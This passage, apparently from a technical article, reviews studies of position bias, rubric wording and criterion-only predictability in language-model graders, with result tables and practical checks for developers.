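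The choice of grader mattered more than the design of the prompt. On 80 chatbot conversations, each graded on six criteria, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the reference labels, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Autorubric's standard precautions, including shuffled score options and three graded examples, improved on a bare prompt by 3.1, 2.7 and 0.2 points respectively. Each setting ran only once. A language model wrote the reference labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with experts.

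In the conversations, Gemini recognised 70% of the replies labelled as too brief but only 14% of those labelled as too long, which affects brevity scores.

### Position bias among score options

To measure position bias among score options, Xu and colleagues had six open models grade with a five-point rubric that listed the scores in ten different orders. Five orders rotated the list (1-2-3-4-5, then 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and the other five rotated the reversed list. Every score appeared twice in every position, so an unbiased grader would choose each position 20% of the time.

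The table gives the results for news summaries that experts had also scored. The last column comes from a related test in which the grader scored four qualities at once.

| Grader | Chose the first option | Chose the last option | Correlation with human scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.433 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.421 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.444 |
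| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.451 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.486 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.507 |

Gemma 3 27B chose the last option almost three times as often as the first, while GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards the first. Yet Gemma 3 27B agreed most with the experts about the summaries, and GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias, agreed least.

For five of the six models, the bias was smallest with three or five options and larger with two or nine, so pass-or-fail criteria don't avoid it.

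Averaging scores over the ten balanced orders cancels position bias by design, but it improves agreement with people only for some graders. Compared with using the normal order ten times, averaging significantly raised the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of grader and dataset, by up to 0.083, and never significantly lowered it. Ten random orders did about as well. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%, because repetition reduces only random error.

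Changes to the prompt helped less. Describing two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, helped most among these and reduced the bias by 34%. Asking the grader to check the text step by step reduced it by 8%, and telling the grader to ignore the order of the options reduced it by 1%. Writing the options as prose instead of a list increased the bias by 21%.

Autorubric shuffles the options once for each answer, which takes less computation than averaging over several orders. This stops the same score from always benefiting from its position, but each grade still depends on the order used. When Rao and Callison-Burch turned shuffling off, accuracy fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4 nano, hardly changed for Gemini and rose by 4.6 points for Llama.

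When one prompt contains several criteria, their order also affects the grades. Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position and found a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. The largest change was in Qwen3.5 9B's average score for one criterion, which shifted by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Grading each criterion in its own call removes this effect, but not the bias toward score options in certain positions.

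These shifts can change which answer wins. When four answers to the same prompt competed, averaging over orders changed the winner from the normal order's on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias can't explain all of this, because GPT-OSS-120B's winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Whole-number scores from a single order often tie, and averaging breaks those ties, so many of the changes may be between answers the grader had scored equally.

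### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made smaller changes to the rubric and counted how many scores changed. Five graders scored 5,421 answers from four benchmarks. The normal prompt listed the scores from 1 to 5, and the altered prompts reversed or shuffled that list or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows the effect on the largest benchmark, which has 2,780 answers with human scores.

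| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Qwen3 8B: scores changed | Qwen3 8B: correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Highest score first | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

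Most of the changed scores moved by one point. The study doesn't report running the normal prompt a second time, so some of these changes could be random error, although the graders ran at temperature 0.

Adding an example answer labelled with the top score had a larger effect, changing 35% to 46% of scores on this benchmark, but this time mostly for the better. Li and colleagues found that a full-mark reference gave some of the highest agreement with human scores. References labelled 1 to 4 were riskier, because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen graders tended to give other answers the same score as the example. A developer who wants to show the grader an average answer should check whether average scores become more common.

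Li and colleagues recommend listing the highest score first or using letters, and they advise against a random order. The evidence for a general rule is weak, since letters helped DeepSeek-V3 but slightly hurt GPT-4o on this benchmark, and a random order gave GPT-4o its best result. Their advice doesn't conflict with averaging grades over several random orders, because averaging reduces all the position biases, while a single random order replaces one with another.

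### Stable agreement can hide changing scores

Reordering the rubric changed up to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, but its correlation with human scores moved by less than 0.03 in every row of the table. The order hardly matters for an average over thousands of answers, but it can change an individual student's essay grade from a 3 to a 4. A developer who tracked only agreement with people would have missed these changes.

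The same problem limits the evidence that Rulers is robust. Hong and colleagues reversed the order of the criteria and reworded the rubric. They report that the method's agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable, but not how many individual scores changed. Locking the checklist guarantees that the grader uses the same wording for every text, which makes comparisons within one project fairer, but it also preserves any bias that the wording causes.

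Repeatability therefore needs a separate test. The developer can grade a sample twice with the normal rubric and once with the order reversed, then count how many scores change between the two normal runs and how many change when the order is reversed. If reversing the order changes many more scores than rerunning the normal rubric, averaging scores over three orders is a reasonable remedy. Comparing the averages with human scores shows whether the extra calls also improve agreement.

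### Verdicts that depend on the criterion alone

A grader could give the same verdict twice even if the answer had little effect on it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this on HealthBench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. Qwen2.5 7B graded answers by four models. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict its verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the answer or the conversation.

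The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "unmet" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 by chance. But for two of the four models, its ordinary accuracy was lower than that of always guessing the more common verdict.

Predictable verdicts can still be correct. Most answers about chest pain will meet the criterion "advises seeing a doctor", and few will meet "states the correct dose for a child", so even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable. Bagaria and colleagues recognised that differences in difficulty between criteria could explain their result, and ran two further tests.

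In the first test, Mistral 7B wrote one answer meant to meet a criterion and another meant to violate it. The grader's verdict changed in the right direction for 37.7% of 493 pairs, changed in the wrong direction for 17.8%, and stayed the same for the rest. In the second test, the answer stayed the same and the criterion changed to its opposite. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In most of the other cases, the grader marked both versions of the criterion as unmet.

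The second test may overstate the problem. The opposite of "advises seeing a doctor" could be "advises against seeing a doctor", and an answer that mentions no doctor fails both. The first test is more convincing, although a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and may not always have followed its instructions. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand. They tested only one small grader, so the rates may be much lower for current large models, and they did not test a remedy.

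Their first test is easy to adapt for checking a new rubric. For each criterion, the developer writes one answer that clearly meets it, then makes a second version that fails by changing only the relevant sentence. For the bleach question, one version would name chlorine gas and the other would leave it out. If the grader gives both versions the same verdict, the developer should reword the criterion or use a stronger grader.
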